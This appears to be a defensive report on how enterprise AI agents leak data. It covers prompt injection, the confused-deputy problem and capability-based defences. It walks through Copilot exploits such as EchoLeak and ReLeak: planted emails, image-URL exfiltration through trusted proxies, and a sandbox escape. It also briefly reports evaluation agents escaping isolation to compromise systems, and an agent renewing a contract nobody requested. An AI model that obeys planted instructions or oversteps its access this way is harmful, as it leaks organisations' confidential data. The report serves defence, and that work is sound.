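# Data Theft and Data Leakage Through Enterprise AI Agents, and Why Existing Security Models Miss It

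## How a company's AI agent works and how data theft is normally caught

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and acting on their results. Companies connect agents to mail, shared files, customer records and business software so that an employee can request work in one sentence. These connections can also let data leave the company. An outsider can plant text where the agent will read it, and the agent may then send documents to that outsider while passing every permission check. An agent can also give data to the wrong person with no outsider involved. Exfiltration is the security term for moving data out of an organisation to someone not entitled to it.

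Many of the connections between agents and business software follow one standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced it in 2024, and SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes it as the de facto standard. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits above 400 million, a fourfold rise within the year. An unknown share of these downloads comes from automated builds, so the figure is a better measure of growth than of how many companies run agents. In May 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain jointly issued guidance on adopting agents carefully (CISA, 2026).

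### One request, step by step

When a purchasing manager types "summarise this week's supplier emails", software around the model puts that sentence into a longer prompt before sending it to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt is a list of standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes on the working environment, and finally the user's message. Each message has a role that determines how much weight it carries. From most to least weight, the roles are system, developer, user, and assistant, which marks the model's own earlier output. An office assistant's prompt needs much the same parts.

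Some products fetch material before the model runs. Microsoft calls this step "grounding" in its 365 Copilot assistant. The software looks up relevant emails, chats and documents in the company's own Microsoft data, adds text from them to the prompt, and then sends the prompt to the model.

In other agents, the model fetches data by making tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that the model writes and ordinary software carries out. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that the request names a tool and supplies arguments. For a mail search, these might be a date range and a sender. The result comes back as text, images, audio or structured data. The model chooses the tool based on the user's request and the tool descriptions in its prompt.

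The agent then works in a loop. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call. If it outputs a tool call, the software executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again. For the supplier emails, one call might search the mailbox, another open a message that mentions a new price list, and another read the attachment. Bolin notes that an agent can make hundreds of calls in a single turn.

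All this text goes into the context window, which holds everything the model reads at once, from every source. Each model's window has a maximum size, measured in tokens (fragments of text that the model processes as numbers), and both input and output count toward the limit. When a Codex conversation grows too long, the software replaces the history with a shorter version. Until then, it sends the history to the model with each new message. An email that the agent opened in the morning can still be in the window when the manager asks an unrelated question that afternoon.

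A connector is the software that links an agent to a service such as mail or a database. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a host application runs several clients, and each client talks to exactly one server, which provides access to one service or a small group of functions. MCP's *Architecture* (2026) deliberately keeps the servers separate and specifies that none should be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server. The host keeps the full history and combines the context from all of them. The mail server may receive a request for messages and the accounts server a request for a balance, but both results end up in the same context window, and the model can copy text from one result into its next request to the other server.

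At this point, the protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that the application show users what a call contains before sending it, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration". The protocol uses "should" for both, which in technical standards marks a recommendation, not a requirement, so a product that asks for no confirmation can still conform.

The agent also needs permission to open the mailbox, and it usually relies on the user's own. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes how this works, largely through OAuth, a long-established standard that lets a program act on someone's account without holding the password. The program gets a token and sends it with its requests. A refresh token lets the program obtain new ones, so a long task can continue after the user has turned to other things. Administrators can also set this up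 centrally. In Anthropic's version, an administrator authorises a connector once, and employees inherit access through the groups they already belong to.

Microsoft limits Copilot to data that the signed-in user may already open, which keeps a junior employee's assistant out of the board's papers. But the purchasing manager asked only about a week of supplier emails, and the agent working on that request may have access to every message, chat and document the manager can open.

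The loop ends when the model writes its summary, which is only part of what the agent produced. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the files it changes. Similarly, an office agent's summary may not mention every request the agent sent.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Older software has good ways to keep commands separate from data. A database, for instance, can accept a customer's name through a channel where nothing the customer types will run as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why language models have no such channel. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no built-in separation between the company's standing instructions, the manager's request and a stranger's email.

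*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the result as "a single stream of tokens", with no separation between instructions and data at the source. Ordinary computers also keep programs and data in the same memory, but their operating systems mark some regions of it as non-executable. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds no widely adopted equivalent for language models.

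Developers label text by role and train models to rank system instructions above a user's message and to treat tool output as information only. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models' internal activity follows these labels. They placed identical passages under different role labels and trained simple classifiers to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Then they ran the classifiers on text whose style did not match its label. The internal activity mostly resembled that for the role the text sounded like. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion measured lowest to 70% where it measured highest. The method needs access to a model's internals, so outsiders can apply it only to models with downloadable weights. For those models, it provides strong evidence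 that the labels are a poor boundary between roles.

Prompt injection exploits this weakness. The term dates from 2022 and covers text that gets a model to do something its developer or user did not ask for. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model, often to get round the developer's restrictions or extract the standing instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read on someone else's behalf, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that a recruiter's screening system approves it.

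Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. Greshake and colleagues showed that an outsider with no access to the system could steer the model by planting text where it was likely to retrieve it. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on their own test applications. They listed data theft among the consequences, and gave as a possible case a personal assistant that can read email, access private data and send messages.

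The purchasing manager's mailbox fits that description, and anyone who knows the address can put text into it. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silent Egress* that many assistants also automatically fetch a preview of any link that comes up, so a web page's title and description can enter the context window without the user requesting or seeing them.

Early prompt injections were often direct commands. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective ones now resemble social engineering, in which an attacker gives someone a plausible reason to do something harmful. Software that scans incoming text for malicious passages usually misses well-developed attacks, because detecting them is about as hard as detecting a lie. OpenAI analyses these attacks in terms of a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is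 a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the manager's case, the mailbox is a source and a tool that can send messages outside the company is a sink.

Experts disagree about how far better training can help. David C thinks there is a good chance that engineers will never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they fixed the database version of the attack. He advises designers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with real authority that other people can lead into misusing it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model alone. OpenAI is more hopeful. It reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and it expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human would. But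 OpenAI also runs a check outside the model for cases where the model is deceived. The evidence so far seems to show that refusals reduce the number of successful attacks, but that a company cannot count on the model to refuse every time.

### What the usual controls observe

Companies had defences against data theft long before they had agents. In an ordinary case, a criminal emails an employee a link to a fake login page, collects the password, signs in, installs a program on the employee's laptop, copies the customer list and uploads it somewhere. Different controls monitor different steps.

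Email and web filters cover the first stage of an attack. Email filters check incoming messages for forged senders, malicious attachments and links to fraudulent pages, and web filters stop browsers on the company's network from opening sites with a bad reputation.

Identity and access management (IAM) controls who can sign in and what each account can open. It usually includes multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Many companies add conditional access, which can, for example, block a device that does not meet company policy.

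Endpoint monitoring runs on laptops and servers. It records which programs start, which files they access and which network connections they open, and it can stop a program that behaves like known malware.

User-behaviour analytics builds a profile of each account's usual hours, locations, systems and data volumes, then raises an alert when the account departs from it. For example, a bookkeeper's account that downloads thousands of engineering drawings at three in the morning would stand out.

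Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects content leaving the company by email, upload or USB stick. It looks for recognisable patterns, such as payment card numbers, or for confidentiality labels the company has attached to its documents, and blocks or reports any match.

Most of these tools write logs, and so do the company's devices, applications and cloud services. A security information and event management (SIEM) platform collects and analyses those logs in one place (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025). An analyst can then connect a strange login with a large download ten minutes later, a link that neither log would show by itself. Some companies add a system that responds automatically by following playbooks written in advance.

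Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, lists three classic signs that such tools look for: a phishing link, a malicious program and an anomalous login. Freestone is an executive at Kiteworks, which sells data security products, but few people in the field would dispute the list.

### The company's own agent and the attacker's agent

The purchasing manager's request can go wrong in two ways. An attacker may send an email that poses as a supplier's and contains instructions for the agent, which then collects contracts from the shared drive and sends them to the attacker. The agent can also leak data without an attacker, for example when the manager asks it to send the summary to one supplier and it leaves in the prices that a competing supplier quoted.

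*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It uses "attribution confusion" for an agent that cannot tell its user's instructions from planted ones, and "data flow violation" for data that passes from one tool call into another where it does not belong. In its example of a data flow violation, a user asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate, and the agent sends the teammate sensitive data. The cause of a leak matters more when searching for malicious text, which a mistaken leak does not contain, than when judging the outgoing action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that limits on an agent's actions should apply in the same way to outside manipulation, model error and misaligned objectives.

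In this report, data theft and leakage through enterprise agents means these two cases, in which the company runs the agent. Attackers who use an agent as a hacking tool are a different problem, and so are agents that break in with no criminal behind them. The latter happened when agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, running with reduced safeguards, got past their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An intruding agent, like a human intruder, has to gain access that nobody gave it. The controls described above exist largely to detect that, but the purchasing manager's agent already had its access before the first email arrived.

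## The confused deputy: an agent's authority used for someone else

Engineers knew long before language models that a program with legitimate access can end up using that access for someone else. Such a program is called a confused deputy, after Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

### A compiler and a billing file

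Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in its own directory. To allow this, the engineers had given it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer who had learned the billing file's name entered it as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, even though the customer did not, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

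Hardy considered the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory contained other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The programmers had made no mistake, since their code was correct until the engineers added the extra permission. Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to indicate which authority it was using for a particular write. Tymshare added a command to switch between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and files were not the only thing that needed protection.

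The compiler had ambient authority, meaning that its permissions applied automatically to any file it named, whoever had supplied the name. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and permits a particular use of it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would pass it another for the debugging output. A customer with no capability for the billing file could not direct output there, even if they knew the file's name. Hardy's employer had developed an operating system built on capabilities, so he had a stake in the recommendation, but it does remove the fault, because each write is authorized only by the capability supplied for it.

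### Every check passes

An office agent usually has ambient authority too, because it works with its user's permissions. Suppose a payroll clerk asks one to deal with the morning's mail. The relevant permissions look like this:

| | Send mail to the clerk | Read the clerk's mailbox | Read the payroll file | Send mail from the clerk's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Yes | No | No | No |
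| Clerk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent acting as the clerk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An outsider emails the clerk instructions for the agent. The mail server accepts the email because anyone may write to the clerk. The agent opens the mailbox, and the check passes because the clerk may read it. The agent then follows the outsider's instructions. It opens the payroll file, which the clerk may also read, and sends salary figures to the outsider from the clerk's account, which the clerk may use. The outsider now has data that the top row of the table rules out. None of the checks used that row, because every request after the first email came from the clerk's agent. A permission check takes an account and a resource as input, but not the person whose words led to the request.

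The table also has no cell for the combination that did the damage, reading payroll and then mailing it out. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next, so a user allowed to open a document may not be authorized to transmit it. A company can leave that distinction to a human clerk's judgement.

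Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, classify prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation, in which text from a tool gets the agent to act with the user's authority. They want software to allow or refuse every tool call as the agent makes it, based on both the chain of people and programs that passed on the authority and the origin of the content that prompted the call. Tracking the origin is the difficult part because it requires provenance labels, which are tags that record where data came from and who may receive it.

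An agent can also become a confused deputy for another agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent without a permission can send a request to an agent that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate. Developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

Giving the agent its own account makes the logs clearer, but the payroll column stays the same if the agent sometimes needs the payroll file. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre passes on a stricter rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. In the table, the agent would move to the top row as soon as it read the outsider's email, and the theft would fail. Taken literally, though, the rule would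 also remove the agent's access to the clerk's mailbox, leaving it unable to open the next message.

### What the user meant

In Hardy's case, the only question was whose authority the compiler should use for each write. Its programmers knew which write was for the statistics and which was for the customer, and they could have expressed this with capabilities. An agent's developers don't know in advance what each of its actions will be for, because the user states a goal in prose and the model works out the steps.

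*Trident* (2026), which proposes a design for safer agents, grades requests by how much they leave to outside content. A request to email Jane that the user will be 15 minutes late leaves nothing to outside content. A request to finish the pending tasks in Jane's email about a weekend buffet specifies the sender and subject but leaves the actions to the email. "Do what Jane's email says" specifies only where to look, and carrying it out would include following any instruction an attacker had planted in the email. For requests of this last kind, *Trident* concludes that no policy can always distinguish the user's intent from an attacker's.

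The user's request can also leave open where the data goes. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant asked to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records on the company's own machines or use a hosted service, which receives a copy. The user may never have thought about the difference.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a case with no attacker. An agent that handles invoices finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The company's rules may permit both the vendor and the amount, but a renewal is a contract, and nobody asked the agent to sign one. Hardy's remedy would not help, because the agent would be using the right user's authority for something the user did not want.

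### Taking away one ingredient

A company can avoid much of this uncertainty if a confused agent has no private data to steal or no way to send it out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three things that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The payroll clerk's agent has all three, as did Microsoft 365 Copilot in EchoLeak, an attack that researchers published in 2025. Vendors can fix a vulnerability in their own product, but Willison warns that they cannot protect a user who combines all three by connecting tools from different sources. Tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol make such combinations easy.

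Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

"Changes state" covers actions such as deleting records, which can do harm even if no data leaves. An agent that needs all three properties should not run on its own, and Meta asks for human approval or another reliable check. An agent may change which of the properties it has during a session. For example, it may browse the web first, then switch off outside communication and open internal systems.

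Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant, which loses some usefulness whichever way it complies. Without untrustworthy inputs (A), the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, so it cannot handle email from a new supplier or a job applicant. It can still be attacked, because trusted people forward messages from others. In *Trident*'s main example, the user's manager forwards a caterer's email that contains the attacker's text. Without private data (B), the assistant is safe but cannot summarise anyone's mailbox. This restriction suits a research agent that browses the public web in a browser with no saved logins.

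Without free external communication (C), the assistant writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* (2026), Willison calls this by far the easiest element to restrict without making the system much less useful. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page describes an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's web browsing to stored copies of pages, stops it from downloading files for analysis, and turns off deep research and agent mode. These limits are acceptable for someone who wants a careful chatbot, but they remove most of what a company buys an agent to do. In company workspaces, administrators can leave selected apps connected, but OpenAI advises against enabling any action whose effects an attacker might see.

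Removing one element stops an outsider from stealing data if the removal is complete, but often it isn't. Anthropic restricted the web tool in its Claude chat product so that the model could not build a web address containing stolen data. In July 2026 Willison reported that the researcher Ayush Paul had still extracted a user's name, home city and employer, because the tool could follow links on pages it had already fetched. Anthropic has since removed that ability.

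The rule as written also has limits. Meta states that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, so a leak with no attacker is outside its scope. Willison welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) but then added a correction, objecting that Meta's diagram marks untrusted input plus the power to change state as safe when there is no private data. He says this combination can still do harm.

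Human approval, the rule's fallback, seems even weaker. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, would have blocked 89% of the commands. Anthropic sells the product that did better here, and coding sessions involve more approval requests than most office work. Even so, a company that relies on employees to catch a dangerous request should expect them to miss it often.

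### Granting less authority

Delegated authorisation is more precise than removing a whole element. The user, or a system acting for the user, gives the agent only the authority that the current task needs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends this for high-stakes work, where the agent would receive permissions just in time and lose them when the task ends. OpenAI describes a task token that ties the agent to the person who started the task and to a permitted purpose. The agent exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each valid for one resource and one action. The standards are not yet adequate. Zhou and Zhang describe the permissions in the Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules as coarse-grained, and a proposal on agent authorisation at the Internet Engineering Task Force was still one group's draft when OpenAI wrote in August.

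Several 2026 designs go back to capabilities. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a signed token binds together an agent, an action, a resource, a declared intent, a session, an expiry time and a maximum number of calls, among other things. An agent may pass a token on to another agent only if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

Here a is the action, r the resource, b the number of calls, e the expiry time and d the number of times the token may still be passed on. The marked letters belong to the new token. Authority can therefore only shrink along the chain, and the chain must end because d falls at each step.

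*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) also restricts which data an agent may carry and where it may send it. In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the main agent delegates the formatting to a helper agent. The helper's grant lets it transform the text and return it to the user. If a clause planted in the contract leads the helper to try sending data to an outside address, software outside the model blocks the attempt because the grant doesn't include that address. Cancelling the task also cancels every grant derived from it.

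The researchers ran 45 attacks on two small open models. One model proposed the attacker's action in 42 of them and the other in 44. The software blocked every one, but any correct implementation would have done so, since each attack required something outside the grant. A longer test, in which agents exchanged messages and could retry, is more informative. Leaks fell from 38 of 45 runs to 9. All nine came from a code-review task in which the agent's legitimate job was to post a comment that outsiders could read.

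Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this will always happen with a check that considers who is acting, for what purpose, with which labels and towards which destination, but ignores the content of the message. If such a check permits a harmless comment, it must also permit an otherwise identical one that contains a secret. A filter that inspected the content stopped all the leaks, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks. A plain allowlist of destinations leaked exactly as often as the capabilities did. It also allowed all ten attempts to act after a task was cancelled or to send the wrong data to a permitted destination, all of which the capabilities refused.

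Security then depends on what the grant allows. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside destination to it for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. Someone also has to turn the user's request into a grant. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes translating the request into a written policy that a person can review, but notes that researchers still need ways to detect ambiguity in the translation. Letting a model revise the policy during the task is risky. Progent, an earlier defence, updates the policy after reading tool results, so text planted in those results can widen the permissions. In *Trident*'s tests, 7.0% to 41.8% of attacks on Progent succeeded when the user approved every update.

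### Whether the deputy can stop being confused

Hardy's confused deputy problem has a fix, but David C doubts that engineers will ever fully fix prompt injection. David C concludes that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Supporters of capabilities answer that a confused model need not cause harm if software outside the model decides which actions are allowed. *Trident* is the best evidence for this so far. In its design, one model plans without reading untrusted text, another reads that text but has no permissions, and a third writes the policy from trusted inputs alone. Machine-checked proofs show that the central guarantees hold however the models behave. On 45 new tasks, nearly all of which have a plan that depends partly on outside content, no attack succeeded when the user rejected every approval request that showed the attacker's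 action. When the user approved everything, 3.4% to 4.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 12.9% to 68.1% with no defence. The agent still completed 54% to 74% of its tasks under attack. With CaMeL, an older design that fixes the plan before reading any outside content, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed fewer than 10% of its tasks.

*Trident*'s results also support David C. On the three tasks that asked the agent to do what an email says, between 13.9% and 27.8% of attacks succeeded when the user approved everything. Three tasks are too few for a precise rate, but the cause is clear enough. The attacker's instruction resembles the ones the user asked the agent to follow. The proofs cover only which actions the agent takes, and *Trident* does not guarantee confidentiality. Even accepting a meeting invitation tells the sender that the user is free at that hour.

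Models themselves might also become very hard to confuse. Anthropic commissioned a test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its Claude models running in auto mode. Willison would like to believe the result but wants more independent confirmation. Caution is reasonable because, even if the attempts were independent, zero in 720 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, and the attempts came from only 72 scenarios. Attackers also adapt. Willison's 2025 post describes how researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, kept adjusting their attacks on 12 published defences until they could beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of those defences were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. Resistance also depends on the kind of request. In *Trident*'s tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, resisted every attack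 on an established benchmark with no added defence, but attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs when the tasks let what the model read determine more of the plan.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. David C also recommends safeguards outside the model, and Tran-Truong and colleagues do not claim to have solved prompt injection. Capabilities limit what a confused agent can reach, and they work well when the task is narrow. If the payroll clerk wants only a summary of the morning's mail, the agent needs no access to the payroll file, so no email can make it open that file. If the clerk wants it to answer employees' questions about their pay, the agent needs both the file and the ability to reply, and the model has to decide whose salary to disclose to whom.

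## Leaks from AI assistants that read company mail and files

An agent that cannot send email may still be able to send data out. In early 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot could not email anyone by itself, as Reddy and Gujral point out in *EchoLeak* (2025), but a web browser displayed its answers. To display a picture, a browser has to request it from an address, and whoever runs the server at that address can read the request. Researchers showed that an outsider's email could make Copilot put company data into the address of a picture. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025. By December 2026, researchers had disclosed four more sets of flaws in Microsoft's Copilot products, two of which again involved pictures in Copilot's answers.

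### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, then the research department of Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the team's head, Ravia (2025), describes an attacker who has no account at the company and cannot question Copilot, which only employees can use. The attacker can only send an employee an email, from any address. The employee does not have to open it, and Ravia knew of no setting that an administrator could have used to prevent the theft. Researchers call such an attack zero-click because it needs no mistake from the victim. The employee does have to ask Copilot a question at some point, but this is a normal use of the product.

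When the employee asks about the company's leave policy, for example, the grounding step can retrieve a stranger's email just as it can a colleague's. The attacker controls what the email is about but not what the employee asks, and Aim Labs found that a single email could be retrieved for questions on various topics. Once retrieved, the stranger's text is in the context window with internal documents and the earlier conversation.

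Microsoft had several controls against the attack. The first was a classifier, a model trained to recognise prompt injections and stop them before they reach Copilot's main model. Aim Labs got past it with an email that read like ordinary work instructions from one person to another. Ravia blames a shortage of good examples of real injections for training such classifiers. More examples would probably help, but the classifier could judge emails only by their wording, and companies routinely send each other harmless requests for information.

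The second control was Microsoft software that removed links to outside addresses from Copilot's answers before the employee saw them. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. Markdown has more than one way to write a link, and the software recognised only some of them. This is a familiar kind of error, in which a filter and the program behind it interpret the same text differently. An attacker who used a link still needed the employee to click on it, but the same gap applied to pictures, which a browser loads without a click.

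The third control was the content security policy, a web page's list of the domains from which the browser may load material. Copilot's page allowed pictures from about thirty domains, nearly all of them Microsoft's, so the browser blocked requests to the attacker's server. Aim Labs therefore looked for a service on the list that would pass a request along. It found one in SharePoint, but the employee had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site before it would work. A Teams service did not require this step. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams then fetched the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data.

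Security engineers call this weakness server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a trusted server to make a request the outsider chooses. Teams was therefore the second confused deputy in the attack, after Copilot. Copilot used the employee's access on the attacker's behalf, and Teams used its place on the list to fetch whatever address it was given, as the policy allowed.

Copilot also normally cites its sources, which might have alerted the employee to the strange email, but the email's instructions suppressed the citation. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken link or picture.

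Anything in the context window could leak this way, including the chat history and whatever the software had just retrieved. Microsoft began repairs in April 2025, deployed the full fix on its own servers in May and published its advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs disclosed the attack. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Microsoft said it had found no evidence of anyone using the flaw.

### LLM scope violation

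Ravia accepts that EchoLeak is an indirect prompt injection but considers that category too broad to help defenders much. He proposes a narrower term, "LLM scope violation" (LLM stands for large language model). A scope violation happens when instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context window without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the untrusted source was an email from outside the company and the trusted data were the company's own documents. He compares this with buffer overflows, a large family of memory errors. Once engineers had a separate name for overflows in the stack, a region of memory, they could build a protection specifically for those.

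His comparison suggests that a defence could check for scope violations by looking at how text from outside the company relates to text from inside it in the context window. A classifier that reads only the email has to guess the email's purpose. Aim Security built a product on the idea of such checks, so it had a commercial reason to present the category as new.

Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a comment that takes its title from Ravia's report, called the attack an extended variant of one that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products. Ravia answers that those demonstrations needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page, or could extract only very restricted data. That distinction seems fair, since EchoLeak was new in how little it required of the victim and how much data it could take. The underlying fault is still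 the one Hardy described in 1988.

Whether an action is a scope violation depends mostly on the words "without the user's explicit consent" in the definition. If a supplier emails to ask for last month's order total and the purchasing manager tells Copilot to draft a reply, the supplier's text leads the model to internal data, as the manager intends. If the manager had only asked for a summary of the morning's mail, the same steps would be a scope violation. Software that enforces the rule therefore has to know what the user agreed to, which users seldom state.

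### Attacks that start with a link

Varonis, a data security company, disclosed the next three attacks, each of which required one click from the victim. A web link can open Copilot with a question already filled in. Varonis found that Copilot would run any text in the link, including instructions to search for data and send it out. The company calls this parameter-to-prompt injection, because the part of a web address that holds the text is called a parameter.

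Such a link leads to a genuine Microsoft site, so filters that block fraudulent addresses would normally let it through. The attacker's text arrives as the user's own message, which the model is supposed to follow, whereas in EchoLeak it arrived in an email, which a well-trained model should treat only as information. Even a model that ignored all instructions in retrieved text would therefore still have followed the attacker's instructions here.

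Varonis called the first attack Reprompt and demonstrated it on Copilot Personal, the consumer product. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* explains that Copilot's safeguard against leaks checked only the first outgoing web request. The attacker's server could also return new instructions after each reply, so the link the victim clicked did not show what the attacker would eventually take. In Varonis's account, which the Cloud Security Alliance republished, the attacker kept control even after the victim closed the chat. Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version that companies use.

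In June 2026 Varonis showed that the same entry point worked there too. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Enterprise Search, which looks through a company's mail, calendars and files. The authors write that they were surprised, since they expected the enterprise product to have stronger safeguards. SearchLeak combined three weaknesses, and each was necessary:

- Copilot treated the text in the link as instructions to follow.
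- Microsoft's software made Copilot's answers harmless only after the model had finished writing. The browser displayed the text as it arrived and had already requested the picture by then. Engineers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first.
- The content security policy allowed pictures from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and a Bing image feature fetched outside addresses on request.

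In the demonstration, Varonis extracted the subject line of one email. Even a subject line can help an attacker, because companies often put one-time login codes there, and such a code may let the attacker into another account. Varonis adds that the attack could reach anything the victim could open, including salary data and acquisition plans.

Bing's part in this was partly foreseeable. Ravia had published Copilot's list of allowed domains a year earlier, and Bing was on it. Aim Labs had then used Teams to show that a trusted service could leak data if it fetched URLs for outsiders, which raised the question of whether other services on the list could too.

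Varonis disclosed CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), a chain of flaws in Microsoft Copilot, in August 2026. Its researchers found the flaws partly by asking Copilot questions about itself, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. If a victim clicked once on a prepared link, an attacker could take data from Copilot and the victim's connected apps while Copilot's actions stayed hidden. The attack also planted instructions in Copilot's long-term memory. Blake (2026) notes in *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data* that the attack appears limited to Copilot Personal. CoSnitch therefore matters to companies mainly if their employees use personal Copilot for work.

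### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim Labs became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, one year after its first disclosure, EchoLeak, the team published a sequel. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

All three attacks start as EchoLeak did. An outsider sends an email, the employee doesn't open it, and Copilot retrieves it while answering an ordinary question. Microsoft's injection classifier was still in place. Copilot did not carry out blatant commands, but instructions that resembled legitimate requests got through, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. The attacks differ in how they get the data out.

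One of them (CVE-2026-124115) uses a route already described. Copilot put confidential data into an image's address, the browser loaded the image, and Bing passed the request to the attacker's server. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian news report on the research, notes that SearchLeak had used a similar channel but needed a click.

Another vulnerability (CVE-2026-124132) involved a newer Copilot feature that creates Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and saves them to the company's storage. In the attack, Copilot saved a file containing a link with confidential data in its address. Microsoft's servers followed the link while processing the stored file in the background. In Cato's tests, the data reached an outside server between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. An employee who read Copilot's entire answer would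 not have seen the leak, and a browser policy could not have blocked the request because it never passed through the employee's browser.

The last attack (CVE-2026-78501) sent data directly to an outside server. Copilot can write and run small programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet, in an isolated environment called a sandbox. Microsoft's documentation stated that this sandbox allowed no network traffic in or out, but Cato's researchers got around the isolation, and a program that Copilot ran sent the data out. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same tool, but Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed the flaw there.

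Here are the disclosures side by side. A dash means that the accounts cited here give no value.

| Attack | Product | What the user had to do | Route out | Severity score (0–10) | Repaired | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask an ordinary question | Picture in the answer, through Teams | – (described as critical) | May 2025 | None found by Microsoft |
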